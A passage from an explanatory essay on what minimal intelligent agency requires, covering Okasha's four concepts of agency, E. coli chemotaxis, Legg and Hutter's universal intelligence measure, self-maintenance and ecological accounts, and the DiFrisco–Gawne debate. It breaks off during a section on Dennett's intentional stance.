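# Minimal intelligent agency: does it require foresight, central coordination or a nervous system?

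## What does it mean to call something an intelligent agent?

In the broadest sense, an agent is a system that does things rather than only having things happen to it. In AI textbooks, an intelligent agent also senses its surroundings and changes what it does in response. Neither definition requires a mind, so they cover many systems, including bacteria, ant colonies and thermostats. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether these definitions are too broad. Some hold that a real agent must also foresee the results of its actions, or have one part that directs the rest, or have a nervous system.

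The philosopher Fred Dretske used the example of a rat to distinguish what an animal does from what happens to it. The rat presses a lever with its paw to get food, and then an experimenter takes hold of the paw and moves it. The paw might follow exactly the same path both times, but only the first movement is something the rat did. As Lockery and Stich (1989) explain in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Dretske holds that an event or process inside the rat causes the first movement, while the cause that matters for the second is outside it. He therefore treats behaviour as a process in which an internal state C causes a movement M, rather than as the movement alone.

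This distinction is blurry. Suppose the rat has learned to press the lever when a light comes on. The light is outside the rat, and the rat wouldn't have pressed the lever without it, so the test can't be that all the causes are internal. Lockery and Stich speak of the "salient" causes, but someone still has to judge which causes are salient.

Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps a little. The light triggers the press by producing C, which produces M. The structuring cause is whatever made C lead to that movement rather than another. Lockery and Stich imagine a friend whose thermostat opens the garage door on warm days. The thermostat's bending metal strip explains why the door opened when it did, but not why anyone wired the thermostat to the door, perhaps to cool the house or let the dog out. The rat and the thermostat have much the same kind of triggering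 cause, but an engineer wired the thermostat, whereas the rat's connection between light and lever developed through its own history of rewards.

### Okasha's four concepts

The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts of agency and draws the weakest from Dretske's example of a rat. In this sense, a minimal agent is anything whose behaviour has its immediate cause inside it. Hearts are minimal agents because they beat, and mitochondria are because they make ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. Many machines also qualify. A species does not, because "going" extinct is only the death of its members.

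(Other writers use "minimal agency" for something stronger. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, means by it the most basic distinction between agents and everything else, and starts from Dretske's fuller theory. On that theory, Butlin explains, a system qualifies by learning to produce its outputs selectively in response to its inputs. A heart would presumably fail.)

An intelligent agent has to sense its environment and change its behaviour in response. A thermostat does this. A wind-up clock is a minimal agent because the spring that drives its hands is inside it, but it isn't an intelligent agent because it can't sense its surroundings or respond to them. "Intelligent" here means only flexible. The simplest intelligent agents, which AI textbooks call reflex agents, follow fixed if-then rules about what they sense at that moment. More elaborate ones learn from experience,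 pursue a goal, or search through possible plans before they act. Virtually every organism is an intelligent agent in this sense, and so are single cells within a body and the vertebrate immune system.

Many intelligent agents are also goal-directed, but a system can be goal-directed without having a goal in mind. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) sets out the philosopher Ernest Nagel's two marks of a goal-directed system: it can reach its end state by different routes and from different starting points, and it adjusts itself internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent without any mental picture of that figure.

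The idea of a rational agent comes from economics, where "rational" means consistent in one's choices. If an agent can rank any two of a handful of options, and its rankings never run in a circle, then we can assign each option x a number u(x), its utility, such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. An animal that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is not a rational agent, because no numbers satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). A butterfly choosing which plant to lay its eggs on can be a rational agent if its choices are consistent. Calling it rational means only that it chooses as if it calculated u.

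Finally, an intentional agent is one whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour. Lockery and Stich's example is a man who walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is one there. Most philosophers of action use "agency" in this sense, though they also make finer distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* distinguishes between a woman's head moving, her moving it herself, and her moving it intentionally. On Okasha's view, a bacterium swimming towards oxygen is not an intentional agent, because the correct explanation of its swimming is chemical and includes no belief about where the oxygen is. Some researchers count only humans as intentional agents, while others include many vertebrates.

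Under Dretske's own theory, the trained rat would qualify as an intentional agent. Once rewards have given C control over the paw *because* C indicates that the light is on, C represents the light, and Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least a proto-belief. Lockery and Stich think this notion is useful in animal psychology but a poor model of human belief. So whether the rat is an intentional agent depends partly on one's theory of belief, and more observation of the rat might not settle the question.

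The four concepts don't quite form a hierarchy. People are the standard case of intentional agents, yet their choices often seem to break the rules of rational choice theory, as Wilson points out in a review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. For example, a person with circular preferences is an intentional agent but not a rational one.

### Being an agent and being treated as one

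Biologists sometimes say that female rats kill their malformed pups because the mothers know the pups won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. A biologist can say this without believing that rats reason about resources. Wilson discusses Okasha's starker example of describing a cactus as an agent that wants to survive and has adopted spines as its strategy. This description helps explain why cacti have spines, even though a cactus has no psychology.

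People often conflate two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that organisms are agents. This claim is about what organisms do now, so it would be just as true (or false) of an organism assembled in a laboratory last week. The second is that it is useful to treat organisms as if they were agents, usually to understand how evolution shaped them. The best-known version of this second claim is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the method of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it were rational and had beliefs and desires.

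Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, use a thought experiment to distinguish having goals from being usefully described in terms of goals. They ask whether a thing could keep itself going and reproduce if it were moved elsewhere within its normal environment. A honey bee colony can, and beekeepers move hives all the time, but a heart can't unless a surgeon reconnects it. They conclude that the colony is a candidate for having goals, though they decline to settle whether it has them, and that the heart is a poor candidate. Yet "the heart is for pumping blood" is still a good short explanation, where the full mechanical account would fill a book. Conversely, one can describe step by step how a bacterium regulates its genes without mentioning goals, although a bacterium is a candidate for having them.

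As-if talk can mislead, as Bourrat and Barron illustrate with bees. Biologists once believed that the worker's role was to serve the queen and raise her offspring. This belief obscured a more complicated relationship, in which the workers collectively control the queen.

Views on the literal claim range from full acceptance to outright rejection. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, argue that there is no life without agency. *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) describes a related tradition that makes life the key to agency, which Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues turned into a list of conditions. The philosopher Fulda takes a middle position on single-celled organisms, holding that they are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinkers have. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological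 agency*, reject the whole approach as theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. They criticize the view that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, and Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, objects that their target is too broad.

Much of this dispute comes from switching between Okasha's concepts. If "organisms are agents" means that they are intelligent agents in the AI sense, the claim is true of nearly all organisms and unsurprising. Okasha made roughly this complaint in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), saying that agency often seems "no more than a fancy synonym for phenotypic or behavioral plasticity", meaning the ability to respond differently as circumstances change. If the claim means that organisms are intentional agents, it would be startling, and it is very probably false of bacteria. Anyone who defends the literal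 claim as a discovery needs to define a sense of "agent" between these two.

### Agency without feeling

Whether something is an intelligent agent is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Agency concerns whether a system does things, and intelligence, in the modest sense above, concerns whether it adjusts what it does to its surroundings. Consciousness concerns whether it feels or experiences anything. The rat whose paw the experimenter moves presumably feels the grip, although the movement isn't its own doing. A thermostat acts on a room, but no one has reason to think it feels warm. So "a cell is an agent" means that causes inside the cell move it and that it responds to what is around it, whether or not it feels anything. *Agency* (Pacherie, 2026) likewise treats elementary, intentional and conscious agency as separate topics. Agency and consciousness are still sometimes confused,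 however. James DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that agency is a psychological concept, and the article reports his fear that applying it to all of biology risks crediting all life with a hidden self-awareness. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work he criticises, answered that her notion of agency involves neither conscious desire nor intention.

### Three disputed requirements

The argument over what else an agent needs keeps returning to the same few examples.

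- A thermostat switches the heating on or off according to how far a metal strip has bent.
- A bacterium swims towards food or oxygen, and it is one cell with no neurons.
- A slime mould of the kind that laboratories study is a single giant cell with many nuclei, which spreads over a surface as a network of tubes.
- An ant colony forages, builds and moves house through many workers, each of which meets only its own small part of the nest and its surroundings.
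- Natural selection, the process by which inherited traits that leave more offspring become common, looks for all the world like a designer, and some authors have extended the word "agent" to it.
- A language-model agent is a program in which a model trained on text chooses an action, such as running some code, receives the result as new input, and chooses again.

Foresight has been the most persistently confused requirement, because people use the word for two different abilities. In *Anticipatory Systems*, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one whose present change of state depends on future circumstances, not only on the present or past. Read literally, this puts the cause after the effect, which Rosen gave as one reason scientists had avoided the subject. The problem disappears if something already inside the system stands in for the future. According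 to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr explained goals in a similar way, arguing that a salmon heading for its home stream follows an evolved program that exists before the journey starts.

Anticipation is responding now to something that has not yet happened, by whatever mechanism. A bird that flies south when the temperature drops is anticipating winter, though it may have no idea of winter. Cold autumns came before colder winters for a very long time, and the birds that left early had more descendants. To have foresight, the bird would also need to leave because it had predicted what leaving would lead to. Evidence that an organism prepares for the future therefore shows anticipation, but is not enough to show foresight. Poli (2010), in *The many aspects of anticipation*, draws a related distinction between explicit and implicit anticipation.

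A phrase like "internal control" leaves it unclear whether agency requires central coordination. It can mean control by something inside the system, or control by one particular part that gathers information and directs the rest. Babcock and McShea (2024) note in *Agency as Internal Control* that many writers trace agency to a special sort of functional integration, through which a living thing gains causal power over itself, but they themselves emphasise hierarchy and control. Integration requires only that the parts affect one another enough for the whole to respond as a unit, which can happen with or without a central controller.

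Unity of purpose is also distinct from central coordination, though the two are easily confused. Okasha holds that we can treat an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved because they served one overall goal, its fitness. Some flowering plants don't meet this condition, because they carry mitochondrial genes that spread by making the plant male-sterile. This conflict among a plant's genes doesn't show whether any part of the plant coordinates the rest. Wilson doubts that the condition can be strict, given how much disunity we accept in human agents.

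Requiring a nervous system could mean requiring neurons, or only requiring what neurons do, such as carrying signals from the parts that sense to the parts that move, and changing with experience. Requiring neurons excludes every computer, whatever it does. If only the functions matter, a slime mould's tubes or a chip might also perform them. The same ambiguity affects a more specific argument, that an agent must represent its goal and that only a nervous system can represent anything. Bourrat and Barron report that some researchers accept the second claim while others find it too strong, and that researchers still disagree about whether a bacterium moving along a gradient represents its environment.

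The effect of requiring foresight also depends on the kind of agent. Requiring it of minimal agents would exclude the beating heart, which nobody who calls it a minimal agent thought looked ahead. The requirement would change little for intentional agents, since working out what to do based on one's beliefs and desires already involves some idea of what would follow. The disagreement is over intelligent agents, where one definition covers both a thermostat that follows a single fixed rule and a program that searches through possible futures before it moves.

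## What is the least a system must do to qualify?

Biologists know almost every step between what the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* senses and what it does, so it is a good case for finding the lower limit of intelligent agency. Some definitions set that limit by how well a system performs, some by whether it maintains itself, and some by how flexibly it pursues a goal. *E. coli* does fairly well by all of them, but for reasons that are hard to reconcile.

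### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

*E. coli* is a rod about two micrometres long that swims by rotating several corkscrew-shaped filaments. When all the filaments turn counterclockwise, they bundle together and drive the cell forward in a nearly straight run. When one or more reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new, largely random direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells under a microscope and found that runs lasted a little under a second on average, and tumbles about a seventh of a second. At the speeds they measured, a typical run covers about six body lengths.

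The cell can put off its next tumble while conditions improve, though it can't steer towards food. Berg and Brown's cells made longer runs when they happened to swim up a gradient of an attractant (a chemical that draws bacteria), and runs of roughly ordinary length when they swam down it. That difference is enough to move the cell up the gradient. A blindfolded walker who turned at random every few steps, but waited longer before turning whenever the ground was rising, would climb a hill in the same way.

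This only works if the cell can detect that the concentration is rising. It could compare the concentration now with that of a moment ago, or compare the concentrations at its two ends, though these are so close together that the concentration hardly differs between them. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland tested these possibilities on the related bacterium *Salmonella* by mixing in an attractant so fast that the concentration rose everywhere at once. The cells still stopped tumbling for a while, as they would when swimming up a gradient. Cells that compared their two ends would not have responded, because the concentration was the same at both.

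The comparison takes place in the receptors, the proteins in the cell's membrane that bind the attractant. Unbound receptors activate an enzyme, CheA, which makes tumbling more likely by sending a chemical signal to the motors. When attractant binds, this signal weakens within a fraction of a second. More slowly, another enzyme adds small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, which restore the signal to its usual level. So the number of occupied receptors depends on the concentration now, the number of tags depends on the concentration over the last few seconds, and the tumbling rate depends on the difference. In a steady concentration, however high, tags build up until the cell tumbles as often as before.

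In 1986, Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg measured how far back this memory goes. They fixed each cell to glass by a single filament, so that the motor spun the whole cell, and gave the cells brief pulses of attractant. Attractant sensed in the last second made a cell more likely to keep running, while attractant sensed in the three seconds before that made it less likely. The cell's memory of small changes lasts about four seconds, but the effects of large changes take longer to wear off.

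Julius Adler showed in the 1960s that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't metabolise, so the attraction doesn't depend on the chemical being useful. Experimenters often use methylaspartate, a close relative of the amino acid aspartate, because it attracts the cells but they don't consume it. This behaviour is difficult for several theories of agency to accommodate.

### Scoring performance

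The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to define intelligence by results alone. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reduce a collection of psychologists' definitions to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

In the mathematical version, an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent sends back an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count could notice and change its guess. The environment sets the goal by determining what earns a reward, so nobody has to tell the agent what its goal is.

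The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent, or strictly its policy: the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has passed between agent and environment so far.
- μ is an environment: the matching rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
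- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
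- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment carries in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be marked wrong. This weighting similarly rewards agents that make the simpler guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the aim of tying intelligence to decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

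Three invented environments show how the sum works. In each, a reading is equally likely to rise or fall, and the agent must then either run or tumble. The gradient environment rewards running after a rise and tumbling after a fall. The reversed environment rewards the opposite, and the switching environment rewards whichever action the agent didn't take last time. Suppose that the shortest programs for these environments are 4, 5 and 3 bits long, respectively (real ones would be much longer). There are three agents: the climber follows *E. coli*'s rule with a few mistakes, the coin-flipper acts at random, and the learner starts at random and gradually learns which actions are rewarded.

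| Environment | Weight | Climber's reward | Coin-flipper's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gradient (4 bits) | 1/16 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reversed (5 bits) | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.122** | **0.109** | **0.175** |

The climber is the best of the three at climbing, but overall it barely beats the coin-flipper. Legg and Hutter reach a similar conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. It was superb at one complicated task but useless at everything else, so its universal intelligence was very low.

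The ranking is also fragile, because the length of each description depends on the programming language used. If the gradient environment took 5 bits to describe and the reversed one took 4, the climber's total would drop to 0.097, and the coin-flipper would overtake it. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But a single bit doubles or halves an environment's weight, and here a one-bit change to each description is enough to reverse the order. This may not matter much when comparing a bacterium with a human being, but it matters a good deal at the bottom of the scale, where the scores are close together.

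Nobody can calculate Υ exactly for any real system, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter defend the measure by distinguishing a definition from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although they can check for only some of them. This defence seems fair, and their definition is still useful for settling what would count as evidence.

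Foresight raises an agent's score, but an agent can have a score without it. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates this with a playground slide. In turn k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives nothing, and sliding back down gives 2^(−k). An agent that rests for the first two turns receives 1/32 + 1/64, or just under 0.05, while one that climbs and then slides receives 0.25. An agent that only maximises its next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb. It does worse than an agent that plans two turns ahead, but it is still an agent and still has a score.

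Anything with inputs and outputs has a score on Legg and Hutter's measure. They allow the agent, π, to be a person pressing buttons or a program that prints the digits of √e regardless of its input. The measure therefore ranks agents but sets no lower limit for being one, and someone has to decide beforehand what the agent is, where it ends, and which of its inputs is the reward. For *E. coli*, the choice of reward isn't obvious. A cell in methylaspartate does very well if the reward is attractant, but poorly if the reward is energy, because it can't get energy from methylaspartate. The definition requires neither a living body nor a goal of the agent's own.

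### Keeping oneself going

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from the questions that Legg and Hutter leave to the observer. They propose three conditions for agency that they consider jointly necessary and sufficient: a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and carry out those interactions according to its own norms.

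The first condition is individuality, meaning that a system must define its own boundary. A person can treat a desk, a lamp and a computer as one system, a "workplace", but nothing about those objects makes them one. If agents needed an observer to draw their boundaries, that observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, without end. A cell defines its own boundary, because its chemistry makes the membrane and the membrane holds the chemistry together. Barandiaran and colleagues borrow a phrase from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who said that living things own their identity, whereas artefacts have theirs on loan from the people who use them.

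The second condition, interactional asymmetry, took them more effort to define. They considered saying that the agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. They also considered a statistical test, on which changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings. But someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way for almost the whole descent. Their solution begins with two equations that treat the system's state S and the environment's state E alike:

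dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

The system and its environment each change in a way that depends on both, so the first two equations don't identify either as an agent. A third equation, Δp = H(S), breaks the symmetry, where p stands for some of the conditions under which the two interact. The system changes these conditions at certain times because of its own state. The diver's legs change p by ending contact with the rock, and gravity then causes the fall. *E. coli* changes p when its motors reverse, because its new direction determines how the concentration around it will vary over the next second.

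The third condition is normativity: an action can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the agent itself. Someone with Parkinson's disease is the source of their own tremors, but the tremors aren't actions because they don't meet this condition. A planet's motion doesn't meet it either, since a planet can't fail to obey gravity. Normativity isn't enough without asymmetry. When a mother cat draws her kitten close on a cold night, the kitten's body gets the warmth it needs, but the mother is the one acting.

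Barandiaran and colleagues think that even a protocell, a simple chemical forerunner of the living cell, can satisfy all three conditions. Its reactions form a network in which each process depends on at least one other and keeps at least one other going, so any of them would run down without the others. This gives the protocell its individuality. The network is also the source of its norms, because it falls apart unless certain conditions hold, which makes some events good for the protocell and others bad. The protocell acts if it pumps ions out through its membrane in a way that helps the network persist. In their table of examples, a bacterium that swims along gradients also meets all three conditions.

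A chess program does not qualify as an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. Its designers chose its goal, and losing every game does nothing to the processes that make up the program. The researchers say that nobody should treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone else has fixed. This rules out AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, so the two definitions can disagree completely.

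Barandiaran and colleagues consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary. They suggest that a self-sustaining pattern of habits or brain activity could satisfy the definition as well as a metabolism can. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* applies similar ideas to software. A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells change according to the states of their neighbours, and some patterns on such grids hold together as they move. The paper defines individuality as a structure's ability to preserve its unity in space and time, and self-maintenance as its ability to change its interactions with its surroundings to stay intact. Neither definition refers to chemistry, but someone still has to run the computer, and it is debatable whether a pattern on a grid is precarious in the relevant sense.

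*E. coli* fits the definition less neatly than the table suggests. The bacterium that qualifies in the table is one whose swimming depends on its metabolism. *E. coli* has some receptors that respond to its own energy supply, but its main pathway responds to the attractant whether or not the cell can use it. Under the formal definition, a system is an agent only with respect to a particular interaction, and only if its adjustments help maintain some of the processes that make it up. Swimming towards aspartate meets this condition, but swimming towards methylaspartate, which the cell can't use, doesn't, even though the receptors, tags and motors work in the same way. So either the cell stops being an agent when an experimenter changes the chemical, which is hard to believe, or the adjustments only have to help in normal circumstances. "Normal" presumably means the circumstances in which the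 mechanism evolved, but then the norm no longer comes only from how the cell is organised now. Barandiaran and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they ask what to say about a reflex that is adaptive but works independently of the rest of the organism, and they leave it unanswered.

Reproduction raises a similar problem. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they develop anaemia, internal bleeding and liver damage, and they die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers keep apart from females live longer. If an animal's norms are the conditions for its own survival, mating violates them, but it would be odd to conclude that the males aren't acting when they mate. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* tentatively suggests treating an organism's goals and the way it pursues them as two timescales of a single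 process, one evolutionary and the other within a lifetime. That may be right, but accepting it means giving up the attractive idea that one can find an organism's norms just by looking at how it works today.

### Pursuing a goal with what is available

The philosophers Denis Walsh and Fermín Fulda define agency by what a system does over a range of situations, rather than by its internal organisation. On this ecological account, an agent has a goal and a repertoire of possible responses, and it tends to produce the response its goal calls for in its current situation. They describe these situations in terms of affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers a creature with particular abilities. For example, a sugar gradient affords climbing only to a bacterium that can swim. *Forces, friction and fractionation*, a review of Walsh's book *Organisms, Agency,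 and Evolution*, finds this account intuitive because organisms do seem to have goals and to reach them robustly.

*E. coli* swims up gradients of attractants and away from harmful chemicals. When glucose runs low and lactose is available, it switches on a cluster of genes, the lac operon, which lets it digest lactose instead. Swimming and switching genes have little in common mechanically, but each can keep the cell supplied with energy when the other can't. The ecological account concerns this kind of flexibility, which is more than the ability to respond, which is enough to make something an intelligent agent in Okasha's sense.

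Fulda reached the account through a dilemma about bacteria, set out in his essay *Natural Agency*. If only things that think can be agents, then bacteria must either be mere automata, which underrates how well they adapt, or have full-blown cognition, which overrates them. Fulda rejects the premise that only thinkers can be agents, and holds that bacteria are agents without a thinker's responsiveness to reasons. A person who kept following a smell and never found food would eventually stop trusting the smell, but an *E. coli* cell never learns to distrust methylaspartate, however many times it climbs a gradient of it.

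The "overrating" half of this dilemma is more convincing than the other. Someone can call a bacterium a mechanism and still accept that it adapts superbly, since the receptors and tags explain how it does so. Calling it a "mere automaton" belittles it only if mechanisms can't be agents, which is part of the dispute.

The harder problem for the ecological account is to say what a system's goal is. Walsh, Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek define a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches or maintains by making adaptive responses across a range of conditions. DiFrisco and Gawne object in *Biological agency* that animals reliably end up dead, from all sorts of starting points, and that gravity reliably keeps them near the ground, yet neither is a goal. A decent reply is that an animal doesn't vary its behaviour so as to die, and if something delays its death, it doesn't find another way to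 get there. But this reply doesn't help to distinguish between closely related goals. *E. coli*'s goal could be to reach attractant, to get food, to survive or to divide, and its swimming in an aspartate gradient fits all four. In methylaspartate the cell reaches attractant but gets no food, and watching it swim won't show which of these is its goal. DiFrisco and Gawne would identify the goal by asking what natural selection favoured, which makes it a fact about the cell's ancestors.

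The ecological account doesn't refer to cells or metabolism, so a machine with a wide enough repertoire could in principle qualify. The account also does little to explain why the goal belongs to the system and not to its designer, which is the strongest part of Barandiaran and colleagues' account. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, compares the two approaches by two standards. A naturalistic theory should be able to locate agency among causes, and it should show that agency explains something we couldn't explain without it. DiFrisco and Gawne think no theory can meet the second standard.

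### Does biological agency explain anything?

They argue that explaining something by "the organism's agency" is either redundant or mysterious. Biologists explain how a wound heals by describing how blood clots, how inflammation starts and stops, how new tissue grows, and which signals control each stage, and they can add that natural selection tuned those signals. If "the organism's agency" is another name for part of this explanation, it is redundant. If it is meant as a further cause, it is mysterious, because nobody has said how to detect it or how to vary it in an experiment while holding everything else steady.

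DiFrisco and Gawne argue that no experiment can show that the whole organism causes something, because one would have to change the whole without changing any of its parts, which is impossible. A biologist can instead change a temperature, a protein or a behaviour. They accept that causes can act at larger scales. For instance, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane controls the proteins embedded in it, and an experimenter can change that voltage, but they see nothing to gain by crediting the voltage with agency. They treat the lac operon in the same way, as a system with two stable states, and ask why anyone who sees a decision in it wouldn't also see one in the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that switches between patterns.

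The last comparison is an objection only to loose uses of "decision". The chemical mixture doesn't use its switching to keep itself going, so it fails the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, and it has no obvious goal that an ecological theorist could point to. DiFrisco and Gawne exempt self-maintenance theories from their main attack. Those theories use cell chemistry to explain agency, not the reverse, so DiFrisco and Gawne consider the word "agency" inessential to the explanation.

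Sultan, one of the biologists they criticise, told Quanta Magazine that they had misunderstood her. In her account, nothing about agency is "spooky", because it is the physical outcome of natural processes, and its presence throughout life is a testable hypothesis. She, Moczek and Walsh had argued in 2022 that agency could fill gaps left by gene-centred research into how traits develop, how organisms inherit them and how new ones originate. Her reply answers the charge that agency is mysterious, but makes it harder to answer the charge that it is redundant. If a plant's agency is the outcome of the processes by which it grows broader leaves in shade, then those processes seem to fill the gaps. Her hypothesis is also testable only if some possible result would count against it, and it is hard to think of one if every organism that adjusts to its conditions is an agent.

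The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell holds that organisms are real causes and not just vehicles for their genes. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept much of this, since they allow causes at every scale. But they would deny that the cause is ever the organism as a whole, and they seem right about chemotaxis. The tumbling rate depends on the difference between occupied receptors and tags, which is a property of one system inside the cell that experimenters know how to manipulate. It is less clear that one such system could explain how a hare dodges a fox, because so much of the animal's condition and past experience affects which way it turns.

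Mitchell is also wary of looking for a lower limit. He thinks agency isn't something a system either has or lacks, and that lists of criteria encourage people to treat it that way. DiFrisco and Gawne object to the idea of degrees of agency. They argue that the wingless dinosaurs from which birds descended couldn't fly "to a lesser degree", and that saying they could wouldn't help explain how flight evolved. Ball replies that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, that agency means conscious deliberation, of which bacteria have none. Degrees can make sense without implying a faint version of a human mind, as they do for universal intelligence. But a scale of agency needs a definition of what it measures, and the word "agency" alone doesn't supply one.

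Ball's main reply is that DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a rival explanation. He sees it as a phenomenon that needs explaining, like photosynthesis. Nobody calls photosynthesis redundant just because its molecular steps can be listed instead. Natural selection doesn't explain agency away either. Selection explains why animals get hungry, but not how hunger works in the brain or when a hungry fox will decide that a particular hare isn't worth chasing.

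Ball is right that an evolutionary explanation doesn't replace an account of how something works, but this doesn't yet show that agency is a useful category. "Photosynthesis" is a useful category because the processes it covers share much of their chemistry, so what a botanist learns from spinach also applies to algae. A theory of agency would have to be based on something comparable that bacteria, hares and people have in common. Quanta's essay, though sympathetic to the idea, concedes that no such theory exists yet. Mitchell calls what the concept adds "a really key question", and his colleague Henry Potter thinks the way forward is to find measurable indicators of different dimensions of agency.

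Bourrat and Barron make the more modest claim that describing a system in terms of goals can suggest hypotheses about how it works. Chemotaxis supports this claim. Bacteria reliably reach higher concentrations of an attractant, but they are too short to compare the concentrations at their two ends. Those facts alone give good reason to look for a memory, which bacteria do have.

Thinking in terms of goals has led to at least one general result. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi, John Doyle and colleagues asked how *E. coli* returns to exactly its usual tumbling rate after a lasting change in concentration, even when the amounts of its proteins vary. They showed that a system can only do this reliably if it contains some form of integral feedback, in which the controller adds up past errors and keeps correcting until the error is zero. In the cell, methyl tags add up the errors, and a car's cruise control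 can use the same principle. Biologists therefore know what to look for in any cell that holds a quantity steady in the same way. But the result comes from control theory, and nobody needed the concept of an agent to discover it. To answer DiFrisco and Gawne, defenders of biological agency need a similar result that control theory doesn't already provide.

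## How can an agent be told from a mere mechanism?

Anyone can invent a goal for anything that behaves at all. We could say that a thermostat turns the heating on because it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, or that a rock rolls down a hill because it wants to get to the bottom. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives two more far-fetched examples. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock, and a broken thermostat that always brings the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so.

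This problem has a mathematical version in inverse reinforcement learning, where a researcher watches a system act and works out what reward it could be maximising. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng pointed out that a reward of zero for every outcome always fits, because every action is then equally good and whatever the system does is optimal. Behaviour alone can therefore never rule out that a system has a goal, so a definition of agency that only requires behaviour to fit some goal will include everything.

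### The electron

One definition of agency from the philosophy of physics includes almost everything. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions with them. The model can be as simple as sorting inputs into categories. They think an electron could in principle be an agent if it sorted its interactions by position and spin (a property that makes it behave like a tiny magnet), though they admit that this is counterintuitive.

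They also write that an elementary particle can't be an agent, because it has no parts. They reconcile the two statements by making agency depend on perspective. An atom can qualify if a physicist treats it as a collection of particles, but not if she treats it as a single unit.

Barzegar and colleagues want a notion of agency between the physicist Carlo Rovelli's, which covers every interacting system, and those that require a degree of consciousness. They exclude systems that store information without using it. That is a sensible place to look for a limit, but they don't explain how using information differs from merely being changed by it. A magnetic field can turn an electron's spin, and the new spin affects how the electron responds to the next field. But a rock that loses a corner on its first bounce also bounces differently the second time, so it is hard to see why the electron would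 count as having modelled its surroundings if the rock doesn't.

### The intentional stance

Dennett asks which way of predicting a system's behavior works best. From the physical stance, we predict what it will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. From the design stance, we rely on how its makers meant it to work, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. From the intentional stance, we rely on the beliefs and desires we suppose it has. If the intentional stance works better than the other two, or as well for much less effort, the system is an agent in the only sense Dennett thinks we need.

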